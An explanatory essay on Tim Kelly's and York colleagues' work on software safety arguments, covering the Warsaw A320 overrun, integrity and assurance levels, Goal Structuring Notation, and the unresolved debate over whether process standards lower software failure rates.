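# Tim Kelly on software safety arguments and the lack of consensus in software assurance

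## Software, safety cases and the two kinds of standard

Tim Kelly is a safety engineering researcher who spent two decades at the University of York, where he became Professor in High Integrity Systems. His work on software addresses how to justify the claim that a program is safe enough to use when it controls something that can kill people, such as an aircraft's brakes. Engineers cannot promise that nothing will ever go wrong, but they can give reasons for confidence. Kelly studies which reasons count and how to set them out so that someone else can check them.

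Kelly started in industry in 1991, as a sponsored student at a Rolls-Royce centre in Derby, he recalls in an interview for the SCSC Newsletter, *60 Seconds with…Tim Kelly* (2020). He was first drawn to software engineering, then became interested in safety through the computers that control aircraft engines. He worked at the University of York from January 1998 to June 2019, according to the university's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a submission to the 2021 national research assessment. He published more than 150 papers and for a time directed the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional community based in Britain. He told the interviewer that he was proudest of his part in developing the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing safety arguments as diagrams. In 2019, after his ordination in the Church of England, he became assistant curate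 of Beverley Minster. He did much of his software work jointly with colleagues, including John McDermid, Rob Weaver, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, and some of the ideas are more theirs than his.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

McDermid (2002) explains in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis* that harm comes about in two basic ways, through an uncontrolled transfer of energy or through the escape of something harmful such as a toxin. Software contains no dangerous energy or toxins, so it cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. It affects safety through the physical processes it controls. Engineers therefore start from the hazards of the whole system, which are states that can lead to an accident, such as a car without brakes. They then ask whether the software could contribute to a hazard by failing, and whether it could contribute to one while doing exactly what its specification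 requires.

Kelly illustrates the second possibility with an accident in *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, a set of lecture slides. On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, failed to stop and hit an earth wall near the end of the runway. Two people died and 54 were injured. The pilots had banked the aircraft to meet an expected crosswind, but the wind had shifted behind them and air traffic control had not told them. By Kelly's approximate figures, they touched down 750 metres along the 2,800-metre runway at 170 knots, and braking began 12 seconds later, when the aircraft had used 1,700 metres of runway and was still moving at 154 knots.

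An A320 slows down on the ground with wheel brakes, reverse engine thrust and spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings. None of these should operate at the wrong moment in flight, so the designers had a requirement that Kelly paraphrases as "Do not deploy Ground Deceleration unless on the ground". He calls it a good idea. The difficulty is that a computer cannot simply know whether the aircraft is on the ground and has to infer it from sensors. In Kelly's simplified version the rules were these:

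- The aircraft counted as on the ground if each of the two main landing gears carried more than 12 tonnes.
- The wheels counted as spinning if those on either gear turned faster than 72 knots.
- Reverse thrust needed the first condition.
- Spoilers and wheel brakes needed either spinning wheels, or the first condition together with a radio altimeter reading below 10 feet.

At Warsaw the aircraft's bank kept the weight off one landing gear. Standing water made the tyres aquaplane, so the wheels were not spinning fast enough either. The altimeter reading was low, but the rules did not treat that as sufficient on its own. Every computer involved worked to its specification, and as a result the aircraft had no braking of any kind at 170 knots. Kelly sums this up as "Correctness != Safety", using the programmer's symbol for "does not equal".

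Kelly is careful about blame. The unbraked aircraft was the hazard, and it led to an accident only in combination with the rain, the tailwind, the long landing and the earth wall. The pilots may also have failed by not overriding the system, although it prevented some of the actions they might have tried. Kelly notes that it is a matter of judgement whether the designers should have considered such a combination credible. He attributes the accident overall to "questionable design" in the circumstances.

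### Random and systematic failure

Random failures have physical causes such as wear and corrosion. Nobody can predict exactly when a warning lamp's bulb will burn out, but a manufacturer who has tested thousands of bulbs knows roughly how often it happens. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification or design. Hardware can fail in both ways, but software has only systematic failures because code does not wear out. Kelly says in the slides that software only does the wrong thing if people designed it that way. He counts the braking logic at Warsaw as a systematic failure because it met its specification but did not do what its designers intended.

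The distinction matters because of how engineers show that a system is reliable enough. For hardware, they can combine test results, service records and industry databases to estimate a failure rate before the equipment enters service. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) explain in *Software safety* why this method works poorly for software, drawing on earlier work by the reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software usually performs relatively new tasks, so past experience helps little. Its behaviour is also discontinuous, so a tiny change of input can produce a completely different output. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles inputs 9 and 10 correctly may fail at 9.5.

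Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The most critical functions on an airliner need a rate near 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion hours. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate by Ricky Butler and George Finelli that establishing such a rate would take 114,155 years of testing, which is a billion hours. Some studies of software already in service have suggested rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, but that evidence comes too late for a regulator who must decide whether the aircraft may fly.

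### Integrity levels and assurance levels

Standards bodies responded by grading software according to what depends on it and asking for more rigorous development at the higher grades. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL sets how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. Engineers choose the level according to how much the function must reduce risk. The table below gives the range of failure rates allowed at each level for functions that operate continuously, and its right-hand column converts each rate into years of continuous operation.

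| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Functions that act only on demand have a separate scale.

Aviation uses development assurance levels (DALs), which run from A to E. According to Wikipedia's article *AC 25.1309-1*, on American guidance for aircraft systems, each level reflects how severe the effects of a failure could be, from catastrophic at level A to no effect on safety at level E. The same guidance limits a catastrophic failure condition to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. Engineers can't infer from level A that software meets that limit. Habli and colleagues write that level A "corresponds to" the rate, but they also report that, under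 the aviation software standard DO-178B, a software level expressly carries no failure rate and may not be used in safety calculations as a hardware failure rate would be.

DO-178B requires more work and stricter testing as the level rises from D to A. By the counts in Kelly's slides, a developer must meet 28 objectives at level D, 57 at level C, 65 at level B and 66 at level A. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, for which testers must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

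That strictest kind of testing would require testers to show that the weight condition in Kelly's simplified version of the wheel-brake rule matters by itself. They would have to keep the wheels below 72 knots and the altitude below 10 feet, then switch the weight condition between true and false. The false case is the situation at Warsaw. The specification calls for no braking and the program applies none, so the test passes. Such tests compare a program with its requirements, and they reveal a bad requirement only if somebody asks whether the expected result is safe.

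### Prescriptive and goal-based standards

DO-178B and IEC 61508 are prescriptive standards. They specify in advance what a developer must do, and the developer gains acceptance by showing compliance. According to Habli and colleagues, nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate directly, so the developer claims instead that following the prescribed process gives sufficient confidence that the safety function works. This approach is usually called process-based assurance, where assurance means justifiable confidence in a claim.

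The claim that replaces a failure rate is about confidence, which concerns the limits of what people know rather than chance events in the world. In his Cambridge talk *Reasoning about Software Safety Integrity and Assurance*, Kelly described developers as exchanging arguments about real-world risk for arguments about confidence. The exchange is sound only if the prescribed process leads to safer software, and by 2001 McDermid and others were questioning whether it does.

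Some regulators had meanwhile begun to ask for a reasoned argument instead of a record of compliance. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, traces the change to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The people responsible had not been wholly ignorant of safety, and standards did exist, but designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had considered safety systematically and thoroughly. Regulators in Europe increasingly required them to demonstrate this.

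UK Defence Standard 00-56 is the main example of a goal-based standard in Kelly's field. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how Issue 3, released in January 2005, stopped mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. The current version, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), still lets contractors choose their own methods but requires them to justify the choice. It does not impose a scheme of integrity levels.

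The contrast between the two kinds of standard is less sharp in practice. Defence contractors must still identify all hazards within the agreed scope, log them, trace every safety requirement to its source and do work that could reveal evidence against their own case. The 2023 revision changed every "should" to "shall". The Ministry left out an integrity scheme because it wants contractors to use civil and other existing standards as far as possible, so work done to a prescriptive standard can still serve as evidence. In aviation, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents the DO-178 process as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one, but an applicant who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects.

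Kelly observes that a list of prescribed requirements is already a kind of safety argument, made at a high level by a third party, since it implies that meeting the requirements gives some degree of safety. Under a goal-based standard, the developer has to make the argument for the particular system and write it down.

### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It must state the use and environment because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting. Kelly's example is a house brick. He asks only that a system be "acceptably safe", since absolute safety is unobtainable.

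A safety case consists of safety requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them. Kelly concluded from reviewing safety cases and talking to practitioners that the argument was the part most often neglected. Engineers would supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis and leave the reader to guess how it related to the safety objectives. He did not think that having a document called the Safety Case necessarily meant an organisation had a safety case. Engineers who did write out the argument did not always do so clearly. Kelly quotes a passage from a real industrial safety case in which cross-references and tangled syntax make it hard to tell what the writer was claiming.

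GSN was York's answer to this problem. In GSN a claim is a "goal". The engineer breaks it down into sub-goals, states the "strategy" behind the breakdown, and continues until each remaining goal rests directly on a piece of evidence, which the notation calls a "solution". Further symbols record the context in which a claim holds. Kelly's worked example concerns the control system of an industrial press, and one branch of it goes like this:

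- Goal: the control system's logic is free of faults.
- Strategy: argue that each software hazard the engineers identified is absent.
- Sub-goal and solutions: after the point of no return, only a component failure can make the press close unintentionally, as a fault tree and hazard-directed test results show.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The sub-goal also uses the distinction between systematic and random failure. If the argument holds, the logic cannot cause this hazard, which leaves only the failure of parts, whose rates engineers know how to estimate. Critics can also see where to challenge the argument. The strategy covers only the hazards that the engineers identified, so it could miss a case like Warsaw if nobody had thought of it.

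By 2003 engineers had used GSN in safety justifications for the Eurofighter's avionics, the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines and the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line. Kelly reported that GSN improved understanding among developers, assessors and regulators and shortened the time they needed to agree on an approach. He presented this as the companies' experience and gave no measurements. He also said in his slides that the notation makes an argument's structure clear but cannot ensure that the argument is good.

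### Editions in force

Most of the York papers discuss editions of the standards that newer ones have replaced. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C, published in 2011, as the current version for airborne software, and the FAA's 2017 guidance recognising it remains active. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, now numbered 00-056, reached Issue 8 in October 2023. Habli and colleagues worked with Issue 4, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007).

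The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second (IEC, 2010), which replaced the first edition of 1998. Voting on the software part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the summary of changes in the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the new text distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that its developers have achieved. It also moves the analysis of how the software could fail from the safety assessment to the earlier stage of designing the software's architecture.

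## 2001 to 2010: doubts about process standards and the lack of consensus

Grading software by integrity level makes sense only if software developed to a higher level fails less often. In his 2001 paper *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, McDermid looked for evidence of this and concluded that the evidence did not support the assumption. Habli and colleagues quote his view that "at minimum the assumption seems questionable", along with his admission that his assessment was not conclusive.

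McDermid wrote a second paper that year with David Pumfrey, *Software Safety: Why is there no Consensus?*, for the 19th International System Safety Conference in Huntsville. Kelly was not an author of either paper, but he joined the debate at the next conference with *Software Safety Arguments*, written with Weaver and McDermid. *Software Safety Arguments* reports that McDermid and Pumfrey had questioned whether higher levels make critical failures less likely, and whether modified condition/decision coverage, the strictest testing in DO-178B, was worth having. McDermid and Pumfrey proposed an "evidence-based" approach instead.

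Weaver and colleagues also explained why nobody could settle the matter with data. Investigators find it hard to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low, so the people who wrote the standards had to rely on judgement. Redmill, whom Habli and colleagues quote, had written in 2000 that the processes for each SIL came from value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim to have met that SIL. Weaver and colleagues called their own views "rather unconventional" and asked for criticism.

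### The Hercules data

Weaver and colleagues cited one body of data, from the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft that Lockheed was developing in the mid-1990s. Its software had to satisfy DO-178B. The UK Ministry of Defence, as the first customer, also required static analysis, which examines code without running it. Lloyd's Register and the firm Aerosystems did this analysis in 1995 and 1996, according to *OpenSSL Bug* (Daniels, 2014), a mailing-list post by an engineer who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams.

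German and Mooney (2001) presented *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* at a British safety symposium, and Andy German published a version in the American defence software journal CrossTalk (2003). The table gives his anomaly rates per thousand lines of code. SPARK is a restricted form of the Ada language, designed for analysis.

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
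| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated) |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. An Ada program of 100,000 lines with the average anomaly rate would contain 2,500 anomalies, and 25 of them would be relevant to safety if that share held. German had also compared level A software with level B and found no significant difference. He concluded from this that even the most extensive testing leaves faults that static analysis can find.

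The software engineer Martyn Thomas went further in *Issues in Safety Assurance* (2003), telling a conference that higher-level practices had not affected the defect rates and that the industry should abandon SILs. He listed some of the safety anomalies, including warnings that the software failed to send, misleading displays and a process that did not disengage when required. He also argued that SILs are based on the assumption that stronger methods cost more and are therefore justified only for the most critical software. Because several projects had cut both defects and costs, Thomas concluded that developers should use the better methods at every level.

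The data can't support that conclusion. Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, explains that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts received it. The analysts also counted everything they found, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels had analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write it.

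This weakens the comparison between levels most. Level A differs from level B largely in how thoroughly developers must test and check the code, so nobody can tell from code that had not reached that stage whether the extra work helps. At most, the comparison suggests that developers had not initially written cleaner code for level A. Levels A and B also differ by only one objective, and a comparison with level D would have been a better test. Thomas, who had relied on the published account for years, wrote to Daniels that it "certainly misled me".

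The differences between languages are somewhat more credible, and Daniels accepts them as a description of what the analysts found. But only one program used SPARK, and he recalls that suppliers differed even more than languages did. Ellims (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, asks whether the better results came from SPARK or from the people writing in it.

### Fault counts and failure rates

In 2006, McDermid and Kelly published *Software in Safety Critical Systems* in the nuclear industry journal *Nuclear Future*. According to a catalogue summary, they doubted that predicting failure rates and flaw densities was worthwhile, and they advised engineers to try to avoid erroneous data values rather than depend on SILs. Erroneous data values are a specific way software can go wrong, and York's methods for building safety arguments also start from specific failures of this kind.

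The article gave a rule of thumb for fault density that engineers still use. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) quotes it as about one fault per thousand lines for world-class software and fewer than 0.1 for exceptional software. In Stroud's own case, a mature industrial control product, an analysis tool reported 2,462 findings, or 14.85 per thousand lines. After his team sorted them, eight significant issues remained, or 0.07 per thousand lines. The Hercules figures include spelling mistakes, so they resemble Stroud's raw findings more than his significant issues.

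Even a fault density of 0.07 is not enough to work out how often the product will fail. Stroud describes a timer that could read a clock while the clock's value was only half updated. He calculated that a single device would do this about once in 20.8 years, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Among 60 devices, it would happen every four months. If that fault were dangerous, it alone would rule out SIL 2, despite the code's exceptionally low fault density.

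Other faults very rarely cause failures. Ladkin (2005) cites Edward Adams's analysis of design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Counting faults gives each of these the same weight as Stroud's timer.

### How much testing can show

Testing lets engineers observe failures directly, but it takes time. For testing before release, Habli and colleagues gave a limit of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which they took from the 2006 article. A short calculation explains this limit.

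Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ must run it until that probability falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this happens when λT is about 3, so they need about 3/λ hours without a failure.

| Rate to demonstrate (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | On one unit | On 1,000 units |
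|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli's 114,155 years is the average time one unit would run before failing at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A failure-free test of that length would give only 63% confidence that the rate was low enough, so the test time in the table is three times as long.

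Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but the calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble real use. Testing a thousand copies of the A320's braking software would not have exposed the problem at Warsaw unless somebody had included that combination of bank, water and wind. If testers find a failure and programmers fix it, the program is new and, strictly, the count starts again. Thomas thought that even an exceptional amount of testing was unlikely to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour at 99% confidence, and showing that rate takes about five years on one unit. By his reckoning, testing could not practically demonstrate even SIL 1, the lowest level.

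People on different sides of the argument accept this limit. According to Ladkin, the consensus ends at the next step, which is deciding what reliability or safety people can reasonably claim for a program.

### From integrity to assurance

In 2010, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly distinguished assurance from integrity, which is how reliably a safety function works. Engineers usually set the requirement for integrity, as a failure rate, but compliance with a prescriptive standard gives assurance only about the development process.

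Habli and colleagues call the distance between the two an inductive gap. True premises guarantee the conclusion of a deductive argument, but only make the conclusion of an inductive argument probable. Most safety arguments are inductive because software and its specifications are complex and uncertain. Prescriptive standards leave the reasoning that connects the two unstated. Habli and colleagues want the developer to supply that reasoning in a product-based argument, which is based on evidence about how the software itself behaves.

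Habli and colleagues give the example of a long-range air-to-air missile whose software must help prevent a premature launch, with an integrity requirement of 2 × 10⁻⁸. The design uses two differently built components for the launch interlocks. A fault in one need not defeat the other, so each can have a looser integrity target. If the requirement is a probability and the two fail independently, each could fail with a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Habli and colleagues do not make this calculation, and they say that a precise value would be problematic. German gives a reason for caution in CrossTalk: designers tend to make the same mistakes, and it is hard to prove that two systems are really dissimilar.

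The argument then has to support each component separately. The designers have no further feature to lower a component's failure rate, so they turn to black-box testing, which checks outputs without examining the code, and to a mathematical analysis of the component's possible states. This evidence improves their knowledge of the component's reliability but not the reliability itself, so from this point the argument is only about assurance. Habli and colleagues require the assurance to be "commensurate" with the integrity the component needs.

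The development process still matters, because the developer has to show that the evidence is trustworthy. For the missile's tests, the developer would argue that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that the test cases covered every safety requirement, and that the tests used the final code on the intended hardware. A mathematical proof needs similar support, since people make mistakes in proofs and the model may not match the running program. The more the safety argument depends on a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind it must be. Work done for DO-178B can supply much of this evidence, but the developer may need more, such as an analysis of how the software design could fail.

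This narrows the gap but does not close it, because Habli and colleagues offer no way to convert a degree of assurance into a failure rate. They concede that judgements of assurance will always be subjective, and hope that the person making the argument and the person reviewing it will agree. A systems engineer who asks whether the software achieves 2 × 10⁻⁸ will rarely get a yes. Under a prescriptive standard, the engineer is told that the developers followed the process for that level. With a product-based argument, the engineer at least gets an answer about the function in question. Habli and colleagues support their case with reasoning and a worked example, but they do not compare the failure rates of software developed in the two ways.

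They also foresaw that developers and certifiers would need model arguments to learn from, but companies rarely publish successful safety cases because they contain sensitive data. Developers might also treat any published model as the preferred means of compliance and go back to following a template.

### Evidence from service

Roger Short, a retired railway engineer, tried to find out whether systems built to SIL 4 achieve its target of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) added up the operating hours of railway signalling equipment. He counted 300 million hours for on-board train control units and 410 million for four types of interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of such a system, and he reasoned that one would have attracted public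 attention.

Observing no accidents does not prove that the rate is zero, so Short assumed one accident in 710 million hours, a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 95% rule used above gives a more cautious upper bound of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is still within the SIL 4 range. Short left out many systems for lack of data, so the true accident rate may well be lower.

SIL targets, however, concern unsafe failures, most of which may not cause an accident. Short had first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures, one during testing before the equipment entered service. Companies have good reasons not to publish records of them, and a wrong signal may go unnoticed if no train is near. Given the hours he counted, his accident figure supports the SIL 4 target only if there are at most about seven unsafe failures per accident. He tried to estimate the real ratio by analogy with trains that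 pass signals at danger.

The hours are rough estimates. Short assumed that installations grew steadily over time, and for one product he estimated the number of interlockings by assuming that each controlled 50 signals. Some of the systems predate the European railway standards, although he argues that those standards mostly recorded existing good practice.

Short's result is good news about signalling, but it does not answer McDermid's question. He looked only at SIL 4, so he could not show that equipment at lower levels fails more often. The railway software standard also specifies the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, so following it cannot by itself explain a tenfold difference between them.

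In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examine what it would take to test whether a safety standard works. They describe reliance on an untested standard as an experiment in which people learn only afterwards whether the systems were safe. A good safety record does not show that the standard works, because the developers' care might explain both their compliance and the safety of their systems. Standards also change between editions, and some assessors are more lenient than others. A proper study would need confidential data from companies and experimental subjects who resemble real development teams.

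It would also need a definition of success. Graydon and Holloway report several from a workshop they organised in 2014. A standard might work by reducing uncertainty about the software's behaviour, preventing particular mistakes, keeping out incompetent developers, or giving certifiers grounds to refuse a bad system. The worst Hercules program fits the last two. According to Daniels, the representative responsible for checking compliance rejected it, and another supplier provided a replacement. McDermid's test, which looks for lower failure rates at higher levels, could miss such a benefit.

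### The dispute over failure statistics

Short's method assumes that failures caused by design mistakes have a measurable rate. He argues that such failures look random to an operator who does not know about the mistake, and that even a worn component fails for physical reasons that would be predictable if anyone knew enough about it. He accepts that nobody can predict the rate from the development process, and claims only to measure it afterwards.

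Daniels and a co-author, Tudor, attacked the use of such statistics in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They argue that software defects need different treatment from random hardware failures, and that statistical methods rest on unwarranted assumptions that lead to overly optimistic failure rates. They were worried that companies were lobbying for permission to use software in safety-critical applications based on its service history, even if nobody had developed it to any standard. They were also worried that the European aviation regulator was promoting dissimilar software in the belief that independent teams would deliver extremely high reliability, which is a stronger version of the reasoning in the missile example.

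The standards differ on this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not inspire confidence. IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although it acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Short's work partly answers the objection. His figure records what happened to a fleet of signalling equipment, so it does not depend on any theory of why software fails. It is much weaker as a prediction for a new product, or for the same product after a software change or on a different railway, because future failures may come from faults that past use never triggered.

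The positions differed on what evidence to accept as well as on process. Daniels defended DO-178B but distrusted failure rates for software. Thomas wanted to abandon SILs, and would accept only independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing unless the main parties explicitly agreed to less. The York group accepted a wider range of evidence, provided the developer argued for its relevance.

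Safety engineers were still arguing in 2025 about the question McDermid asked in 2001. In a mailing list exchange titled *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, one participant offered the operating histories of civil aircraft software as evidence that the standards work. Another replied that reliable products show only that companies can build them, and that companies would have to publish what they did and how reliable the results were to provide evidence about the processes.

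## 2002 to 2010: building a safety argument from hazardous software failures

In 2002 Weaver and colleagues proposed a way for developers to decide which behaviour to address when basing a safety argument on how the software behaves. Developers would start from the hazards of the whole system and work down to the specific ways the software could contribute to them, which Weaver and colleagues called hazardous software failure modes. They would then make a case about each one, whatever process had produced the code. Weaver and colleagues hoped this would also help with older software and commercial products, which often lack the records that a process standard requires.

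### Five kinds of failure

Weaver and colleagues treated each output of a program as a service, which can fail in five ways:

- Omission: the software does not deliver an output when it should.
- Commission: the software delivers an output when it should not.
- Early: the output comes too soon.
- Late: the output comes too late.
- Value: the output is wrong.

They based the list on a York doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999), which adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, to software. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through a plant's design and uses guide words such as "more" and "less" to suggest how each flow could go wrong. Pumfrey did the same with flows of information. He first tried a large set of precise guide words, but analysts kept suggesting important failures that fitted none of them, so he went back to a few general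 ones.

In one trial, an engineer at British Aerospace Airbus used the method on a partly completed design and found a problem that the project team had discovered only in rig testing. The analysis cost less than a twenty-fifth of the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warned that this one find distorted the figures, and that the method more realistically cost about as much as existing ones.

Pumfrey also thought that guide words could make people complacent, because a team that has gone through them all may believe it has thought of everything. The categories also overlap, since an output that never comes is infinitely late. At Warsaw the brakes came on late, but every computer worked to its specification, so the software's outputs were presumably on time but wrong. Engineers who had shown only that the computer never sent its commands late would have missed the problem. To guard against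 this, Pumfrey's method has analysts check that the intended behaviour is safe before they look for failures, judging it by the system's purpose rather than its specification.

### Three arguments about a late output

Weaver and colleagues wanted developers to show that the software's safety requirements are valid, satisfied and traceable. Valid requirements are accurate and cover every hazard to which the software can contribute. Traceable requirements can be followed through every stage of development and safety analysis. The arguments for validity and traceability are similar for every requirement, but the argument that the software satisfies a requirement depends on the kind of failure. Weaver and colleagues therefore drew a reusable GSN diagram, called a pattern, for each kind of failure, with blanks that the developer fills in for a particular system.

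One of their examples is a late output. Suppose that an aircraft's brake controller must send a command to the brakes within 50 milliseconds of the pilot pressing the pedal. The developer can argue in three ways that late commands are acceptable:

- They cannot occur. Analysis of the code gives the longest time it can take to run, and analysis of the scheduling shows that it always runs in time.
- They are rare enough. The developer combines test results with an analysis of how often each kind of input arises in use.
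- The system detects and handles them. A watchdog timer notices that a command is overdue and starts a backup response. The developer also shows that this happens too rarely to make the braking unstable.

Developers can combine the last two arguments. Weaver and colleagues advised choosing whatever would satisfy the assessor at the lowest cost. For a critical function, the argument from rarity soon requires more than testing can show.

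To argue that late commands cannot occur, the developer must rule out every cause. Weaver and colleagues borrowed a rule from fault trees that sorts the causes into three groups. A primary cause lies in the controller's own code, which may take too long to run. A secondary cause lies in another component, such as one that reads the pedal sensor and passes the result on late. The third is a scheduling failure, in which the processor does not run the controller when it should. The developer must also show that the controller has the resources it needs, such as memory buffers.

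Secondary causes require the developer to repeat the argument, showing that the sensor component is on time, then whatever supplies that component, and so on. The design of the software can limit this repetition. A late reading delays the command if the controller waits for each new sensor reading, but not if it takes the latest reading from shared memory at regular intervals. With shared memory, the controller may act on an old reading, which the developer must deal with as a failure of value.

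### Judging the evidence

At the bottom of the argument, each claim needs evidence. Weaver and colleagues distinguished three types by the work they do:

- Direct evidence shows that the software meets the claim. A calculation of the controller's longest running time is an example.
- Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that competent people did the calculation and used the delivered version of the code.
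- Reinforcement evidence supports a more demanding claim than the direct evidence can support alone. A record of safe service is an example.

Normally a claim needs direct and backing evidence, and the developer adds reinforcement only if they are too weak.

The developer then considers relevance, coverage and independence. Relevance is how directly the evidence addresses the claim, and coverage is how much of the claim it addresses. If the controller depends on four resources and an analysis deals with two, coverage is 50%. A second analysis with 50% coverage does not necessarily bring the total to 100%, because it may deal with the same two resources.

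Independence matters because two pieces of evidence can share a mistake. Testing and static analysis are conceptually independent, since only testing runs the program. Tests on a desktop computer and on the aircraft's own hardware differ only in mechanism. Weaver and colleagues gave more weight to conceptual independence, but it does not help if both methods rely on the same incorrect diagram of the program.

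Weaver and colleagues proposed a rule to replace SILs. A safety-critical claim should have at least two conceptually independent items of evidence. A less critical claim would need only one, because more than one such claim would have to fail before a hazard arose. This rule is simpler than a table of prescribed techniques, and it ties the evidence to particular hazards. But it still relies on judgement to sort claims into two grades, and Weaver and colleagues gave no data to show that two items are enough. They planned a direct comparison with existing standards and named validation as the most important remaining work.

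Weaver, Despotou and colleagues explained in *Combining Software Evidence* (2005) that how much a second item of evidence adds also depends on its place in the argument. In a "linked" argument, each item covers a different part of the claim, so the argument fails if any item is missing. The primary, secondary and scheduling branches of the timing argument are linked in this way. In a "convergent" argument, each item supports the whole claim separately, so the claim still has some support if one item fails. For example, tests and static analysis might both show that the controller's code is fast enough.

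### Faults in Weaver's patterns

Weaver developed the patterns into a full catalogue in his 2003 thesis. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins and Kelly credit him with designing patterns that connect into one coherent argument about software, but find three weaknesses.

Weaver concentrated on reducing the danger from known failure modes and gave too little prominence to other parts of software assurance. He also dealt with traceability at a single point in the argument, although developers build up confidence in it gradually as they work out the design. His patterns were rigid and left little room for alternative strategies, which a new technology or design technique might need.

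Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56 required a safety argument but did not explain how to construct one. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues report that the lack of guidance affected many projects, including the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, whose project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The Ministry of Defence commissioned a "Standard of Best Practice" (SoBP) from a research initiative at York, which finished the first issue in August 2009. That year, Hawkins and Kelly presented the method for constructing arguments in a conference paper, *A Systematic Approach for Developing Software Safety Arguments*.

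### Five linked patterns

The 2009 approach has five patterns, which fit together into one argument:

- The high-level pattern lists each system hazard to which the software may contribute, and claims that every contribution is acceptably managed.
- The software contribution pattern carries each of those claims down through the design.
- The requirements identification pattern supports the claim that the safety requirements at one level of design adequately capture those from the level above.
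- The hazardous contribution pattern supports the claim that the developers have dealt with any new dangers that arise at that level.
- The argument justification pattern supports the claim that the argument as a whole is sufficient.

Hawkins and Kelly call the levels of design "tiers". They took the idea from a proposal by Jaffe and colleagues to improve the concepts behind DO-178B. A typical project might go from software requirements to an architecture, then to detailed design and code. At each tier the developer can support a requirement with evidence, pass it to the next tier, or do both. This repeats until every requirement has evidence. Because the number of tiers can vary, the patterns suit many development processes.

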